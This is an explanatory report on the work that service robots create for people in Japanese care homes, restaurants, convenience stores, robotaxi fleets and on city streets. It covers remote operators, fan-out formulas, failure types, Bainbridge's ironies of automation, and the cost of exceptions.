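The figures in the second column are much larger than those in the first. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes that struggle to recruit may be the ones that turn to robots, and that their empty posts would hide any gain in a simple comparison. Using the subsidies avoids this problem, provided that prefectures didn't hand them out in response to local shortages. The researchers found that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, and they allowed for other subsidies, such as those for recruiting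 workers. These checks make the assumption more believable, though nothing can prove it.

The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. The average home had 42 care workers, so a rise of 28% means about 12 more people, which is a lot to attribute to a robot that the prefecture subsidized by $1,000 or less. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), a later study by three of the same economists, used surveys from 2020 and 2022 and found a much smaller link. Homes had 7.7 monitoring robots on average, and doubling a home's number went with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses, according to the economists' summary for the Cato Institute. The study has no equivalent of the subsidies, so it can't show which caused which, but a home manager would find its figure plausible.

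Robots made managers in the survey less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem. The estimate for actual turnover pointed the same way but was too uncertain to count as a finding. Stanford's announcement of the study, Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, makes stronger claims than the paper. It describes a comparison of staffing trends, but the data come from a single year and do not follow homes over time.

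The later surveys by Lee and colleagues also covered the residents. Homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, had fewer cases of pressure ulcers (bed sores) and used restraints less. They also had fewer staff leave. As robots did more of some tasks, care workers put more effort into what the economists call "human touch" tasks, close to the opposite of what Wright saw at Sakura. Mobility robots, which help residents move about, were associated with more falls. A frail person who tries to walk more has more chances to fall, so these robots may be helping residents move and causing harm at the same time. Each fall also makes work for the staff.

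### How Wright and the economists can both be right

The two kinds of study cover very different robots. In the 2017 survey, 14.9% of homes had monitoring robots, but only 3.3% had floor-standing lifters like Hug, and 2.8% had communication robots, the group closest to Paro and Pepper. We can therefore learn a good deal about monitors from the survey, but very little about the machines that Wright watched.

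Monitoring robots track how residents sleep and move, and alert staff when someone is about to fall out of bed. Experience Life's *Can Robots Rescue Our Nursing Homes?* describes systems of video screens, bed pads and sensors. They would barely fit the international standard's definition of a robot, because they move nothing. Japan's economy ministry requires a care robot to sense, decide and act physically, and a government survey evidently counts an alert as enough. A monitor stays where it is installed and can cover several beds, so most of the tasks on Wright's list, such as fetching, explaining and storing, hardly arise. It can also reduce the need for staff to walk round at night checking on people who are asleep. In the survey, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they visited residents' rooms less often.

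The subsidy method probably tilts the results further towards such devices. A grant capped at ¥100,000 covers half the price of a cheap device but only a tenth of one that costs ¥1 million. The method measures the effect of robots on homes that bought one because of the subsidy, and those homes probably bought something inexpensive.

The two kinds of study also measured different things, since Wright recorded tasks and the economists counted people. Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours, and they acknowledge that robots may have had no effect on total hours. If a home replaces one person who works 40 hours a week with two who work 20, it has one more employee and no more labour. There is some evidence in their results that something like this happened. Robots had no detectable effect on revenue, the government fixes the prices that homes charge, and the largest group of homes is about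 97% full. Such a home would find it hard to pay for a quarter more hours, but it could afford more people who each worked fewer.

If hours did rise, that would fit Wright's account, in which robots create tasks that somebody has to do. He warned in 2019 that robots could make care work less secure by breaking it into simpler pieces, and growth entirely in non-regular jobs is what a survey would show if he were right. The economists interpreted the same growth more favourably, as flexible work of a kind that the Japan Nursing Association encourages to reduce stress. The survey cannot show whether the new part-timers wanted part-time work. It gives less support to Wright's suggestion that robots might make it easier to bring in foreign care workers. Homes with robots were more likely to employ them (21% against 14%), but the link disappeared in the estimates based on subsidies, so the robots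 were probably not the reason.

The studies also asked different people. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in January 2020, 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieved workers' mental stress. In the government's survey, 42% of workers who had used the robots said the robots reduced the psychological burden. The questions were not identical, but a gap this large suggests that managers are an unreliable source on how much a machine helps the people who use it.

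Adoption figures also vary widely. Allison, citing Wright, reports a 2019 study in which only about 10% of more than 9,000 care facilities had introduced a care robot. The 2017 survey found robots in 26% of nursing homes, and nearly three-quarters of the homes in the 2022 survey reported at least one. The 10% figure probably includes day centres and agencies that send carers to people's own homes, which have little use for bed monitors. The 2022 figure comes from homes that chose to answer a questionnaire about robots. Asian Robotics Review also reports that some facilities with robots used them only once or twice before putting them into storage.

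On this evidence, robots in care homes reduced strain and unnecessary walking for some staff, and may have helped homes retain staff. Those benefits matter in a job with high turnover, but they are different from what the government was paying for, which was homes that could run with fewer staff.

### The same robot on different wards

The type of machine cannot be the whole explanation, because the same robot can succeed on one ward and fail on another. In *Robots in Organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied a hospital where a robot delivered supplies to the wards on its own. Staff on the postpartum wards, for mothers and newborns, worked the robot into their routines and treated it almost as part of the team, while staff on the medical wards resented it.

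The robot was the same, so the difference had to come from the wards. Patients on the medical wards were sicker, and their nurses had little tolerance for interruptions. A delivery that arrives while a nurse is with a patient is another interruption, even if it saves somebody a walk. The corridors were also busier and more cluttered, so the robot got stuck more often. Staff there felt that using the robot took more effort than it saved.

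That last complaint matters when counting savings. A hospital that counts only the trips its porters no longer make will conclude that the robot saves labour, and will then be puzzled when nurses resist it. The nurses have to stop, unload the robot and clear trolleys out of its way, and they gain nothing from the porters' saved trips.

Restaurants have fewer of these difficulties, and the best-known deployment there has lasted. Skylark, which runs the Gusto chain of family restaurants in Japan, began using cat-faced delivery robots in 2021 and had about 3,000 of them in some 2,100 restaurants by the end of 2022. Pudu Robotics, which plans the fully robotic hotel near Shenzhen, makes the robots. Staff put the plates on the robot's shelves and select a table, and the diners take their own food off the shelves when the robot arrives.

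Skylark's arrangement avoids most of the problems on the medical wards. The worker who loads the robot would otherwise have carried the plates, so the same person does the extra work and gets the benefit. Diners do the unloading, which moves some of the work to customers, but they are already sitting at the table waiting for the food. The floor is flat, the tables don't move, and waiting for a child to get out of the way delays one meal by a few seconds. The number of robots shows that the company thought them worth buying well beyond a trial, but not how many hours they saved.

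The robots that lightened the work in these cases took over tasks that staff were glad to give up, such as vacuuming, carrying plates or checking on people asleep, and they could run unattended. A humanoid that leads an exercise class with a care worker beside it saves little, if any, work. The building also mattered, because even a useful robot becomes a burden if it keeps blocking a corridor.

These conditions conflict for lifting. According to a May 2026 Asia Times article based on research with developers and others, aids for lifting, mobility and routine monitoring are expected to spread most widely. In a survey by Eggleston and colleagues, 88% of managers agreed that lifters of Hug's general type reduce physical strain. But a floor lifter always needs an operator, and at Sakura it took over a task the staff wanted to keep. A home could reasonably buy one to protect its workers' backs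 if it schedules enough staff for the extra minutes the lifter takes.

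## How much of the robots' work was done by people far away?

The care workers at Sakura stood next to the robots they looked after. Many other service robots depend on remote operators, who watch, advise or steer a machine over a network and whom customers rarely see. The share of the work these operators do varies widely. At a Japanese railway station, an operator controlled a guide robot for more than half of the time it spent with visitors. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars, or less than two minutes of staff time per trip.

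### The listener behind the talking robot

From about 2008, Takayuki Kanda, Dylan Glas, Masahiro Shiomi and colleagues at ATR, a research institute in Kyoto, reported trials of talking robots in shopping malls and at a railway station. The robots could find people, approach them and give directions, but often could not make out what people said, so a person listened for them.

*Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station* (Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2011) describes how an operator helped Robovie, a robot that could give directions to 38 nearby places. Robovie worked alone until it ran into trouble, for example when it had offered directions twice and detected no reply. A window on the operator's screen then turned red. The operator watched through ceiling cameras, listened through the robot's microphone and picked the next action from a menu, such as directions to the bus stop.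 The robot did the talking and pointing, and went back to working alone once the visitor had left.

Over six days, the robot gave correct directions to 29.9% of 77 visitors on its own and to 68.1% of 91 visitors with an operator. Speech recognition errors caused most of the failures when the robot worked alone. The software had got more than 90% of words right in a noisy laboratory test, but at the station it correctly recognised only 334 of the 1,571 sentences it detected, or 21%.

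Shiomi and colleagues report that the operator controlled the robot for 25% of the experiment, but the experiment included long stretches when nobody was near it. Of the 20,078 seconds the robot spent with visitors, the operator controlled it for 11,527, or 57%. This second figure is a better measure of how much human work a conversation took, though the 25% is useful for planning shifts.

Help from the operator often came too late. The system called the operator in 72 of the 85 cases where a visitor needed one, but within ten seconds in only 32. Even with an operator available, most of the remaining failures happened because the visitor left before the operator took over.

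The researchers did not tell visitors about the operator. They thought telling them would have made little difference, and cited an experiment in which two-thirds of participants felt they were dealing with the robot itself even when they knew a person was operating it. They added that visitors would have to be told if a robot handled personal information.

In the malls, too, people handled speech that the robots could not recognize. During one 25-day trial with 2,642 interactions, an operator also supplied knowledge that the robot lacked, which the researchers later used to make it more autonomous. *Field trial of an information-providing robot in a shopping mall* describes a later robot that its developers meant to be fully autonomous. It worked for 53.4 hours over 11 days without a major failure, but a person still had to recognize speech for it. Speech recognition has improved so much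 since then that an operator today would probably work on other problems.

One operator could handle several of these robots. In *Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots* (2008), one person controlled up to four, operating one while monitoring the rest. Glas, Kanda and Ishiguro then tried a similar system with moving robots in a shopping arcade, where the software had to rank urgent conversations against navigation problems that could wait. Software could also help find customers. In a mall trial by Shiomi, Kanda and colleagues (2009), four robots met 414 people, and laser sensors identified those who had stopped or were strolling.

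One operator can watch four robots on a screen but can follow only one voice at a time, which makes it hard to run several talking robots at once. *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) treats the need to listen to several conversations at once as the special difficulty of operating such robots. Operators of search robots work mostly from maps and pictures.

### Taking over when a robot is stuck

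Apart from full remote control, remote operators work in two main ways, which leave different amounts of the work to the robot. In a takeover, the robot works alone until it gets stuck, and the operator then steers it by hand until it can carry on. When giving advice, the operator answers a question or suggests a route, and the robot's software determines whether to act on it. The station operator's job fell between the two, because the operator chose the action but the robot carried it out.

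Telexistence, a Tokyo start-up, relies on operators to take over from its robot, TX SCARA, an arm that runs on a track behind the drinks shelves of convenience stores. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, whose technology the robot uses, cameras scan the shelves for drinks that are running low, and software plans how to restock them. If a drink topples over, an operator takes manual control through a virtual-reality system and fixes the problem, so shop staff don't have to interrupt their work.

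The operators work in Manila. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*, which draws on reporting by the news site Rest of World, says that employees of Astro Robotics monitor the robots day and night. Telexistence has put the machines in more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores since 2022. The operators earn $250 to $315 a month, according to The Portugal News (2025). Astro Robotics' founder, Juan Paolo Villonco, told Rest of World that the arrangement allows companies to offshore physical work. Japan is short of workers and cautious about immigration, and the arrangement lets people in Manila operate robots in Tokyo without moving there.

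In 2022 the South China Morning Post reported the company's claims that the robots could work without human help 98% of the time and that each replaced one to three hours of work per store per day. Across 300 stores that would be 300 to 900 hours a day, but the net saving is smaller because this figure doesn't subtract the hours worked in Manila. FamilyMart pays a monthly fee that covers the robot, its maintenance and the remote workers, so the chain knew about the operators from the start, unlike the customers of some software services that people secretly ran. Shoppers would have had little reason to know, since the robots work in the back room.

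The operators do a small share of the work but make the robot much easier to sell. Genki Sano, Telexistence's chief technology officer, told Microsoft that staff can finish the stocking remotely when a change in the surroundings makes the software fail. The store therefore pays for a full shelf and needn't send anyone to check the last 2%. Telexistence has since expanded the service with a newer robot, TX Ghost, and partnered with Seven-Eleven Japan to develop humanoids.

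Pavement delivery robots have sometimes needed human help far more often. Kiwibot delivered food with small wheeled robots around the University of California, Berkeley. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that workers in Colombia plotted the robots' routes and sent them new instructions every five to ten seconds. The robots steered themselves between instructions. Each worker could handle up to three robots and earned less than $2 an hour, which was above the local minimum wage.

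### Advice to driverless cars

Waymo's remote staff advise its cars. The best evidence about them comes from an inquiry by the US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven self-driving vehicle companies on 3 February 2026. The next day Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some of the company's remote assistants were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo had not hidden the existence of these workers, since in 2024 it had published an outline of how remote assistance worked, but their number and location were much less well known.

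Waymo's letter to Markey (2026) explains how remote advice works. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request to a pool of remote staff, and the system assigns it to a free agent with the right certificate. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps control of its steering and braking, and its software checks the suggestion against sensor data and can reject it. The exchange takes seconds, and the agent then returns to the pool. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the problem before the agent answers.

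No agent watches a particular car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time. Roughly half are in two cities in the Philippines, where they work through contractors under Waymo's supervision, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. The most experienced agents, all in the United States, deal with collisions and the police.

Waymo refused to disclose how often its cars request help or how many cars it has per agent, but its other figures allow a rough check. With 3,000 cars and 70 agents on duty, there are about 43 cars per agent, including any that are parked or charging. Seventy agents working around the clock total 11,760 hours a week, and the cars make more than 400,000 trips a week, so agents cannot spend more than about 1.8 minutes on the average trip if each handles one request at a time. The true figure must be lower, because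 agents spend part of each shift waiting. This rules out the suspicion that someone in Manila or Michigan is driving the car. The cars could still get frequent help, since 1.8 minutes is enough for several exchanges of a few seconds each.

The other six companies also didn't say how often their staff step in. The inquiry's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), covers some of what they did disclose, and their letters contain the rest. "Delay" in the table is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and operator.

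| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve the vehicle's | Michigan | 100–140 |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Nevada | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | United States | 200 |
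| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Give advice | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | United States | 333 at worst |

Only Tesla reported that its staff can drive a car remotely in service, and only after every other option has failed. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained US staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company told Congress it had never used the tool outside training. The distinction between driving and advice matters because delay impairs remote driving much more. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous,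 whereas nobody has established a limit for advice.

Advice can still cause harm. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The car could reject bad suggestions, but that did not prevent the error. A single incident is little evidence of how common such errors are, but it disproves the simplest version of the companies' reassurance, that the software always catches a person's mistake.

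Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, goes further and argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever their companies call them. Judging by Waymo's numbers, "driver" is misleading, because the staff would not have time to do the driving. He is more convincing when he argues that regulators should ask whether the car and its remote assistant are safe together, since testing either alone might have missed the fault in the school bus incident.

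Remote workers' advice can also reduce how much advice the cars need later. Motional told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share had fallen to about 6% after the company improved how its cars change lanes and avoid things. These are shares, so the total number of interactions may not have fallen. Motional also turns the paths its staff have reviewed into training data, much as the ATR team built its operator's knowledge into a mall robot.

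### A café where customers meet the operator

Remote workers are central to the service at the Avatar Robot Café in Nihombashi, central Tokyo. People who cannot easily leave home wait on tables through OriHime-D, a 120-centimetre robot that follows a guideline on the floor and offers drinks on a tray. Tokyo Updates' *An Experimental Café in Nihombashi where Avatar Robots Facilitate Human Connections* describes a small screen on the robot's chest that shows the picture and nickname of its operator, whom the café calls a "pilot". By the end of 2022, about 70 pilots were working through OriHime robots at the café and elsewhere, including a burger chain and Fukuoka's city hall.

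Customers come to the café to meet the pilot, and the pilot gets a job and some company, so a robot that talked by itself would defeat the purpose. The amount of human work is therefore a poor measure of the café's success. A hotel that needed a full-time operator for every robot receptionist would have failed to save labour, but the café exists to create such jobs.

Some pilots have nevertheless run more than one robot. Barbareschi, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) report that disabled workers could control up to four in the café, each with a different function. *I am both here and there* (Barbareschi, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) describes the same kind of parallel control, and one of its nine authors works as an OriHime pilot. A single operator also ran four robots in the ATR trials. The ATR team wanted to spread one person's attention over more robots, while the café gave one worker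 more ways to serve the same customers.

### How many robots one person can run

Whether remote operation saves labour depends largely on fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at once. *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) estimates fan-out from neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator then needs to spend on it.

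Fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. While it works alone, the operator has time to help nine others for 3 minutes each, so one person can operate 27/3 + 1 = 10 robots. But this leaves the operator no spare time, and it works only if the robots need help one after another. If two stop at the same time, one has to wait.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added this waiting time, WT, to the calculation for drones.

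Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each intervention in the example involves 6 minutes of waiting, one person can run only 27/(3 + 6) + 1 = 4 robots. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, is working out what is going on, or hasn't noticed the problem. In one simulation, waiting cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. The formula counts all waiting as operator time. This is reasonable when the operator is trying to understand a camera picture, but less so when the robot is in a queue, because the operator is helping another robot meanwhile.

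In the station trial, the answer depends heavily on whether we count the time when nobody was near the robot. In total, the operator controlled Robovie for 11,527 seconds and left it alone for 34,373, which gives a fan-out of almost exactly four. Without the time when nobody was nearby, the fan-out is only 1.7, so one person could not have kept up with two robots that both had visitors. Robots in the same station would tend to get busy together when a train came in. One solution is to spread an operator's robots over places with different busy periods. Sakai, Kawata and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this in *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations*, with one operator helping robots in several places recommend souvenirs.

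A success rate alone doesn't determine fan-out either. If Telexistence's robots need help 2% of the time, as South China Morning Post reported, one operator could in theory run 98/2 + 1 = 50 of them. But NVIDIA describes the 98% as how often the robot restocks drinks successfully, in which case fan-out depends on how long the robot runs between failures and how long each rescue takes. A robot that placed one drink every 30 seconds and failed with one in 50 would run for about 25 minutes between failures. If each rescue took 5 minutes, one operator could handle only six robots. Applying the formula to AI agents, which also work alone between checks, requires the same two times.

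How long a robot can wait for help depends on what it does. A toppled can in a back room does little harm if it lies there for a few minutes, but a traveller who asks a robot for directions will leave if kept waiting. *How many social robots can one operator control?* (Zheng, Glas and colleagues, 2011) therefore proposes judging a team of operator and talking robots by customer satisfaction. For vehicles, safety comes first. Aurora told Markey that if nobody answers a request, its lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. An overworked operator would then delay the freight without putting other drivers at risk.

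Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are. When they have too much to do, it can call in more people, move work to another centre or reduce the number of taxis available to customers.

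## What happened when robots met a situation they could not handle?

Remote operators rescue many service robots, but only if the robot has a connection and somebody knows it is in trouble. Otherwise the work falls to whoever is nearby, such as a hotel clerk, a nurse or a stranger on the pavement. The amount of work a failure creates for people depends more on who notices it, and how soon, than on its technical cause. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review of 52 studies, cites evidence that robots outside the laboratory often run for only a few hours between failures.

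### What can go wrong

Honig and Oron-Gilad count any departure from ideal, normal or correct behaviour as a failure, including behaviour the designers intended but people find strange. A fault causes an error, which is a bad state inside the system, and the error leads to the failure. If poor light (the fault) disrupts a hotel's face recognition (the error), a guest's door may stay locked (the failure), and a brighter lamp would solve the problem.

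The paper distinguishes technical failures, which come from the robot's hardware or software, from interaction failures, which arise between the robot and its surroundings or people. The table gives examples of both kinds, some taken from the paper.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: hardware | A physical part breaks | The luggage carriers in Sasebo broke down when they got wet |
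| Technical: software design | The programmers chose the wrong behaviour | A robot greets people with "goodbye" |
| Technical: communication | Data between parts of the system goes missing, or is wrong, repeated or badly timed | A camera's warning reaches the wheels too late |
| Technical: processing | A program crashes, misses an event or follows faulty logic | The navigation program crashes halfway down a corridor |
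| Interaction: surroundings | The robot meets conditions it cannot cope with | A delivery robot gets stuck in snow |
| Interaction: social norms | The robot behaves in a way people find rude or odd | It looks away from someone while talking to them |
| Interaction: slip | A person means to do the right thing but does another | Someone presses the wrong button |
| Interaction: lapse | A person forgets something | Someone forgets to turn the robot off |
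| Interaction: mistake | A person does what they intended, but the plan was wrong | A clerk sends a luggage robot out in the rain, believing it is waterproof |
| Interaction: deliberate violation | A person misuses the robot on purpose | Someone steers it into a wall |

Honig and Oron-Gilad rate the damage a failure does to the robot's work separately from the damage it does to people's willingness to go on using the robot. For example, Churi, the in-room doll at a hotel in Sasebo, worked as well after waking a snoring guest as it had before, but the hotel removed all of the dolls.

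Nearly all the studies in the review dealt with technical failures, a few dealt with breaches of social norms, and none dealt with human error. The classification is more useful to engineers than to someone standing next to a broken robot. *Helping or watching it happen*, a study of robot failures in a game, points out that such a person can judge only from what the robot visibly does and what they expect of robots.

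### Who notices the failure

Failures that a robot detects tend to inconvenience people least, because the robot may be able to recover without their help. *Movement acts in breakdown situations* (Schulz, Soma and Holthaus, 2021) describes a robot that would pause or turn on the spot to get over a navigation problem. A robot that can't recover may still be able to call somebody automatically, but the guide robot at the Japanese railway station sometimes failed to call its operator when a visitor needed one.

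In other failures, the software detects nothing wrong, and only a person can spot the problem. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* gives the example of a robot whose record of nearby objects omits a white glue bottle because too much light washed out the camera image. Someone who can see both the bottle and the record has to point out the omission. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) filmed a pedestrian who almost tripped over a delivery robot when it braked abruptly with nothing visible in its way. The robot was probably avoiding an obstacle that wasn't there. *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* (Giuliani, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that robots often miss people's errors too.

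The worst failures are those that nobody notices in time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that automation can hide them, because an automatic controller keeps correcting a drifting process and the readings look normal until the drift is more than the controller can handle. Bainbridge recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A luggage robot stuck in a hotel corridor fails obviously, but the security flaw reported in Tapia, another in-room robot, would have stayed hidden.

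### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about people who run industrial plants, but her reasoning applies to any job that a machine does until something goes wrong. She argued that designers think human operators are unreliable, so they automate as much as they can and leave the operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Automating the easy parts of a job also makes the remaining hard parts more difficult.

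One task left to human operators is to take over when the machine fails, which requires skills people keep only by using them. Experienced plant operators could bring the output to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshot and swung back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may perform like a beginner again. Yet the expert has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

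The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time.

The other task is to watch the machine, and people are bad at it. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator cannot properly check those decisions as the computer makes them.

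A more reliable machine can make its operators less able to deal with its failures, because they get almost no practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may therefore need the largest investment in training. She also reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have. Her remedies included a short period of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap.

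This problem is less serious for many service robots, because almost anyone can pick up a toppled can or carry a tray without practice, and a towel robot that stops in a corridor delays one guest. Bainbridge's argument applies more to the remote staff who advise driverless cars, because they join a scene halfway through and may have only seconds to understand it. It also applies to the drone operators Cummings and Mitchell studied, who lost track of the situation.

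### Strangers who freed the robots

On city streets, the people who help a robot out of trouble often don't work for the company that runs it. *With a Little Help of Humans* (Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, 2022) studied people in Tallinn, Estonia, who helped Starship delivery robots, knee-high boxes on six wheels, when they got stuck in snow. *Inconsequential Encounters* (2025), Dobrosovestnova's doctoral thesis, reports that she watched the robots for one to two hours on each of four days in December 2021 and saw five acts of help. Three passers-by freed a robot from snow by clearing it with a foot or pushing the robot. Another lifted an electric scooter off the pavement, and another pressed the button at a crossing.

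Five acts of help in four to eight hours is a lot, but Dobrosovestnova had gone to an area with one of the city's largest robot fleets, and heavy snow covered the streets on two of the days. She was also alone and could not record everything. Her count shows that help was not rare, but it does not show what share of deliveries depended on it.

Dobrosovestnova analysed 194 posts from Instagram, Facebook and Twitter. Many people found the robots cute, and one thought people had a moral duty to help them. Others objected. One wrote, "Don't give free labor to the company that owns the robots", and another argued that product developers need to see the failures to fix them. Dobrosovestnova thinks pushing a robot out of the snow can be both unpaid work and an act of care. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* quotes a police force that stopped traffic for a robot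 and urged the public to be "humane towards the robots".

Rescues are only a small part of what people on the street do for delivery robots. Pelikan and colleagues ordered goods in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England, and followed the robots, recording about 12 hours of video. A window cleaner stopped work to let a robot through, then told it to hurry up and gave it a small kick. A restaurant worker pulled in a trolley and waited to put down a traffic cone until the robot had passed. Pedestrians walked in single file or turned sideways against a lamp post to make room. Where nobody could make room, the robots waited. Scaffolding held one up for a minute, and bins caused repeated stops of 30 seconds or more.

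The researchers call all this "accommodation work". Even the people doing it may not notice it, and the company would probably count such a delivery as completed by the robot alone.

Robots don't always signal to the people who could help them. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a street study, describes a delivery robot that honked when a person blocked its path but not when the obstacle was a banner, a box, a dog or another delivery robot. It therefore made no request when a passer-by could have moved something for it. Some researchers are designing better requests. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), they built a robot with a peephole, staged situations in which it got stuck, and watched whether curious bystanders would look inside and get involved without being asked directly. Dobrosovestnova is uneasy about using such methods on commercial robots, because a playful prompt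 may be a way to get free work out of people.

### People who got in the way

Children in a Japanese shopping mall kept blocking a robot's path, and some kicked or punched it. Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues built a statistical model of when this happened and combined it with a simulation of how pedestrians move (*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, 2015). The robot could then predict trouble and leave before it started, which reduced the abuse in the mall. Over 13 days of observation, researchers also interviewed 23 children who had abused a mall robot. Most had wanted to see how it would react, or had enjoyed it. Leaving early saves staff from stepping in, but the robot can't serve customers while it is avoiding children.

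Adults obstruct robots for other reasons, including protest. In October 2026, a 78-year-old retired professor was taken away in handcuffs after blocking a delivery robot in her neighbourhood (Wilkins, 2026, *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*). She was willing to risk arrest, and better navigation would not have helped because she objected to the robots being there at all.

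Robots also get in people's way. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes several Coco delivery robots that all changed route at once as they left their station and blocked a pavement.

Dobrosovestnova saw no one bully a robot in Tallinn, but Pelikan and colleagues filmed a pedestrian pulling a robot's antenna. Tallinn may have been unusually friendly to robots, because the Estonians she interviewed were proud of their country's technology.

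### Did apologies help?

*Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010) tested ways a robot could respond after making a mistake. In an online study, 317 people each watched a video of one of two robots, then read a short illustrated story in which a character named Chris asks the robot for a Coke and it brings a Sprite. Depending on the version, the robot then says only "OK", apologises, gives Chris the drink for free, or offers to look again or to learn from a picture of a Coke. In a control version, it brings the right drink.

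Participants rated the service and the robot on five-point scales, where five was best. The ratings in the first row come from a separate comparison, and the notes in brackets refer to the difference from the ratings of a robot that only said "OK".

| What the robot did | Chris's satisfaction | Chris's willingness to use it again | The robot's competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brought the right drink | 4.64 | 4.61 | 4.01 |
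| Brought the wrong drink and said "OK" | 2.16 | 2.66 | 2.99 |
| Apologised | 2.46 (weak evidence) | 3.06 | 3.27 |
| Gave the drink for free | 2.68 | 2.99 (weak evidence) | 3.16 (could be chance) |
| Offered alternatives | 2.36 (could be chance) | 3.12 | 3.20 (could be chance) |

Each response helped in some way, but not by much. The free drink raised satisfaction the most, but restored only about a fifth of what the mistake had taken away. People who valued a good relationship with whoever served them responded best to the apology, while those who mainly wanted efficient service preferred the free drink. Some participants also read a version in which the robot warned Chris beforehand that it might confuse the cans. They liked the robot more, but did not think Chris was more likely to use it again.

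These results cover only the effect of what the robot said, because Chris ended up with the wrong drink in every version where the robot made a mistake. A robot that went back and fetched the Coke might have done much better. The participants were also guessing how an imaginary customer would feel about one kind of error, and the researchers caution that people might react differently to a real robot.

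### When exceptions cost more than the robot saves

An apology may keep a customer, but somebody still has to fetch the right drink. Suppose a task takes a person *t* minutes by hand. With a robot, people spend *c* minutes per task on upkeep, such as loading, charging and checking. A fraction *e* of the tasks end in an exception, and each exception costs *r* minutes of somebody's time. The robot saves work only if

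e × r + c < t

Suppose a delivery takes a person 5 minutes, while a robot needs 1 minute of upkeep per delivery and 12 minutes of staff time per exception. An exception can easily take longer than the delivery itself, because somebody has to find the robot, work out what went wrong and then make the delivery anyway. The robot saves time only if the exception rate e is below (5 − 1)/12, or one in three. A robot that fails one time in ten needs 0.1 × 12 + 1 = 2.2 minutes of staff time per delivery, so it saves more than half the work. One that failed as often as the station robot did without its operator, about seven times in ten, would need 9.4 minutes.

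Upkeep can cancel the time a robot saves even if the robot never fails. If upkeep takes 4 minutes instead of 1, the limit drops to one exception in 12, and at 5 minutes the robot saves no time at all. This may have happened with Hug, the lifting robot at the Sakura care home. Checking also counts as upkeep. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

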